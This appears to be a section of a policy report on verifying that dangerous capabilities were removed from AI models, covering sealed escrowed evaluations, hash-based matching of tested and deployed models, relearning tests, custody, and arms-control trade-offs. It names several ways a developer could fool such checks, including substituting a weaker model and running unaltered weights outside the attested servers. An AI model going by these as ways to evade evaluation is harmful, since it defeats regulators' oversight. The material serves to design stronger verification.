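Escrowed evaluation means testing a model in a sealed or third-party environment that gives the verifier agreed results but not the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that the session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Neither side risked anything valuable, since Anthropic supplied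 GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google has not published. One set of test prompts came from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains AI benchmarks, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran that test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

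1. One side rents a server with a trusted execution environment and starts it. This side can switch the environment off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides obtain a signed hash of the software inside and check that it is what they agreed to.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can first upload a dummy model or dummy test for the other to practise on.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs them. The verifier sends in its encrypted prompts and test code.
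5. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out trade secrets if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both approve, the environment runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they chose.
7. The environment shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its main memory.

The MLCommons prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and other harms, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. A test of a removed capability would need stricter limits on what information leaves the environment, because an answer that shows the model can still help with a pathogen may itself be dangerous. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a simple program can mark the answers inside the environment.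 Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could eventually run evaluations without leaking sensitive information. Such a system might also be able to mark longer answers.

Trask and colleagues give no test scores, so their trial is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini. The procedure also had gaps. Gemini relies on Google's own unpublished components. The engineers decided that replacing them with open ones would be too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could neither read nor check against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system from its source code to confirm that the builds matched.

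A bigger problem is that Google was both the developer and the cloud company in this trial, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantees hold as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against the user. AVERI had little reason to suspect Google of undermining these guarantees to read its prompts. But a regulator checking whether Google had removed a dangerous ability should rent the server from another company.

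### Speed, cost and size

In 2025, four computer scientists at Cambridge built a more cautious version on ordinary processors. Their prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025), shows how much the choice of hardware matters.

| | OpenMined pilot, 2024 | Attestable Audits, 2025 | Gemini trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, rounded to four bits | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
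| Tests | Five rows of public biology data | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Secret prompts |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Four processor cores on Amazon's cloud | One Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |
| Overhead | Under 5 per cent, by Nvidia's figures | About 48 times the cost of an ordinary GPU | Under 5 per cent, by Nvidia's figures |

Most of the Cambridge prototype's extra cost comes from running without a GPU, which made each token 21.7 times as expensive. The sealed environment multiplied the cost by about another 2.2. Together they raised the price of 100,000 tokens from $0.12 to $5.80. The prototype generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU, so a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days instead of 41 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with sealed environments to cost perhaps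 five times as much as an ordinary one, which is much higher than Nvidia's figure. Neither the OpenMined pilot nor the Gemini trial measured the overhead independently.

Model size limits this method more than cost does. The H100 in the Gemini trial has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes would need at least seven such chips for the weights alone. Gu and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia had disabled sealed operation across several H100s. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step. Until the method works on clusters, a verifier can use it on small models but not on the ones the Sanders bill is mainly about.

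Relearning tests need still more room. Besides the weights, ordinary training stores the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections, which commonly comes to about 16 bytes per weight:

8 × 10⁹ weights × 16 bytes = 128 gigabytes

A model with eight billion weights needs only 16 gigabytes of memory to run, but it is too big for one H100 to retrain in the usual way. Methods that train a small number of added weights would fit, but a verifier would have to show that they recover hidden abilities as well as full retraining does.

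### Matching the tested model to the one in service

When the inspector can't see the model being tested, a developer could pass any test by submitting a different model. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests requiring verification that the test uses the same code and weights as training or deployment, which could expose the substitution of a weaker model.

Schnabl and colleagues work out how to do this:

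1. After a test, the sealed environment publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement contains the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, along with the result.
2. Before serving customers, a second sealed environment downloads the statement and hashes the weights that the developer loads into it. If the hashes differ, it stops.
3. With each answer, the customer receives a signed record that ties together the prompt, the answer, the model and the test result.

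An inspector posing as a customer could collect these records and check that the altered model answered each time. Companies already offer something close to the second step. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a service that publishes which versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions it has approved.

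The match has to cover the software as well as the weights. A developer could pass the test using software that redirects the model's activations, like the method described earlier, and then run the model without that software on its own machines. The weights in both places would have the same hash, even though only the tested system had lost the ability.

Schnabl and colleagues also allow the test to use a compressed copy of the model, provided that a sealed environment compressed it and signed a record of doing so. Compression lowers costs, but the compressed Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on a general exam, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. Other settings caused some of that difference. A drop of that size could make a failed removal look successful, so the verifier should insist on testing the full weights.

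A hash match covers only the servers that take part in the check. The developer could run the altered model on those servers for every customer and the original on other servers for its own researchers, and every signed record would still be correct. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that the developer destroyed the original.

### Testing again after the removal

If a copy of the altered model stays in escrow, the verifier can repeat the test whenever researchers find a better way to restore lost abilities, without waiting for the developer to cooperate. The verifier can also be sure it is testing the same file each time.

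A sealed environment suits relearning tests particularly well because a model that regains a dangerous capability stays inside. The tester receives only the model's score and the amount of retraining needed to restore the capability.

Some details of the Gemini trial's procedure would have to change for a removal order. The developer approved the test code, which is reasonable in a voluntary trial, but a developer under an order could use that veto to block the attacks that worry it. The order should therefore fix in advance which kinds of retraining the verifier may run. The verifier could black out the learning rates and other settings in its code, as step 5 allows, so that the developer can't prepare the model for them. If the developer can switch the environment off, any test it cuts short should count as a fail.

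Even with a secure environment and the right model, an evaluation is unreliable if its questions are poor. MIRI writes that AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### Who keeps the escrowed copy?

Escrow can conflict with a promise to delete a model. Keeping the altered model in escrow does no harm, since the developer is allowed to keep it anyway. But the developer has promised to destroy the original, and a cautious verifier may want to keep it after comparing the two models, in case somebody invents a better way to compare them.

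That seems a poor reason to keep a dangerous model for years. The verifier can keep the scores, the hashes and a small fingerprint of the weights instead. If the environment and the tests are ready beforehand, the original should need to be kept for only days or weeks. The order should set a date for destroying it, and the baseline declaration should list the escrowed copy like any other.

The choice of custodian depends on who is checking. A regulator could use a public institute or an auditor, and NIST already has an agreement with OpenMined to develop secure evaluation methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a treaty between rival states limiting what AI systems can do would need attested test results more than any other verification tool, and would need a shared authority to produce them. Such an authority would be an obvious target for spies. It would be safer if it held only encrypted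 files, with the key split between the two states so that neither could open a file alone. Either state could then block a test by withholding its part of the key, but the treaty could treat that as a violation.

To end the escrow, the custodian would destroy both parts of the key in front of both sides and shred the drives. Shutting down the sealed environment affects only the copy inside it. The CPU encrypts its memory, so the contents become unreadable once its encryption key is gone, but Gu and colleagues found that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory while it runs. It relies on blocking access and on a security processor that wipes the memory before the next user gets the chip. To be safe, an inspector could also cut the power.

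### The trade-off between transparency and security

Sealed tests are meant to give the verifier evidence without giving it secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons mainly because this is hard to do. Each side has to see enough to know that the other is complying, but not so much that it gains too large a military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

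They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that watches it. Suppose the future counts for nearly as much as the present. An agreement without inspections can then hold only if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than with neither them nor the agreement, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

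With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the right side is 5, and the agreement holds if *τ* is at least 0.44. If spies and satellites would notice only 20 per cent of attempts, the watching state needs inspectors. But inspectors may also learn which buildings to bomb, and the watching state will be tempted to use that knowledge if it is valuable enough.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War,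 most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

An agreement to delete a model would be harder to sustain than the formula implies. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that both states learn immediately if an attempt to arm succeeds. But a state might never learn that its rival had kept a copy of some weights, so the rival could benefit from both the copy and the agreement. The verifier would therefore need a better chance of catching the rival than the formula requires.

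How severe the trade-off is depends on what the verifier is checking. For a model that the developer has declared, a sealed test makes it fairly mild. Suppose the environment releases only a pass or a fail. After a thousand tests the verifier has received at most

1,000 bits = 125 bytes,

while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes. Reporting scores to a tenth of a percentage point would raise this to about 1,250 bytes. One bit can still be a secret worth having, if it reveals that a rival's model can break into a certain kind of system, but nobody can rebuild a model from it.

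The trade-off is about as severe as it can be for undeclared copies, because an inspector looking for one has to search storage that also holds the developer's other models, its customers' data and possibly military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how dual-use technology affects arms control agreements, argues that the problem is worst where inspectors can't easily tell military uses from civilian ones and where the technology is widespread in civilian industry. Missile silos raise neither difficulty, but fermenters raise both, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax. A storage drive seems worse than a fermenter, because an encrypted drive looks the same whatever is on it. A sealed environment could in principle run the search and report only whether it found a match, but it would have to read every drive the developer owns and would still miss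 encrypted copies.

### Does better analysis make agreement harder?

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that advances in AI may make the trade-off worse. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs. An analyst with good AI tools could detect more undeclared runs from the same evidence, but could also infer more about everything else. Repeated statements that a laboratory is complying, with no further detail, might reveal how often it runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. The monitored state also has to worry about what a rival with better tools could extract from the stored records years later.

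Daley thinks this sets off a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then cite this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which makes the first state more fearful. When a ban on all nuclear tests was under negotiation in 1963, seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

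The argument applies to some methods for verifying deletion. For example, if a developer sends the verifier a hash after every checkpoint, the arrival times show when training started, when it crashed and how long the repairs took. A rival could learn quite a lot about the developer from 90 days of these times.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored side should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. This develops an idea from Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which lists three factors that determine whether a new technology helps or harms arms control: how much one state can see without the other state's help, how easily the other state can hide things, and whether control over information can be demonstrated. Daley admits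 that filterability against a hostile state is still conjecture.

The problem with the hashes, at least, is simple to fix. The developer can send one every three hours, hashing random numbers when there is no new checkpoint, and later open a few of them for the verifier. Information barriers and sealed tests go further by discarding the detailed measurements immediately, so no future system can reanalyse them. But Daley is right that such safeguards don't restrict what a state's intelligence agencies can infer from other sources.

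Other writers are more hopeful. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), published four months before Daley, argued that new tools could make AI agreements credible without making states or companies reveal their secrets. Panda's argument about worst-case planning is also a partial answer, because uncertainty does harm without an agreement too. Domestic politics can hinder agreements, but according to the New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that the uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can also create opportunities for arms control.

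The history Daley cites supports the separate parts of his argument better than it supports the loop. Fear of spying and doubts about detection both damaged the test-ban talks, but better analysis of the evidence did not make the two sides less willing to agree. The INF Treaty, which had some of the most intrusive inspections ever negotiated, came when satellites and computers were far better than in 1963. AI might still be different because it can combine many kinds of evidence at once, but nobody has yet measured how much it could infer from a realistic set of verification records.

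That could be tested before any treaty exists. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that negotiators later used for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he thinks AI can't wait that long. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a small public model from which one side had removed a harmless skill. One team would try to fake the removal, and the other would try to learn as much as it could from the records the test produced.
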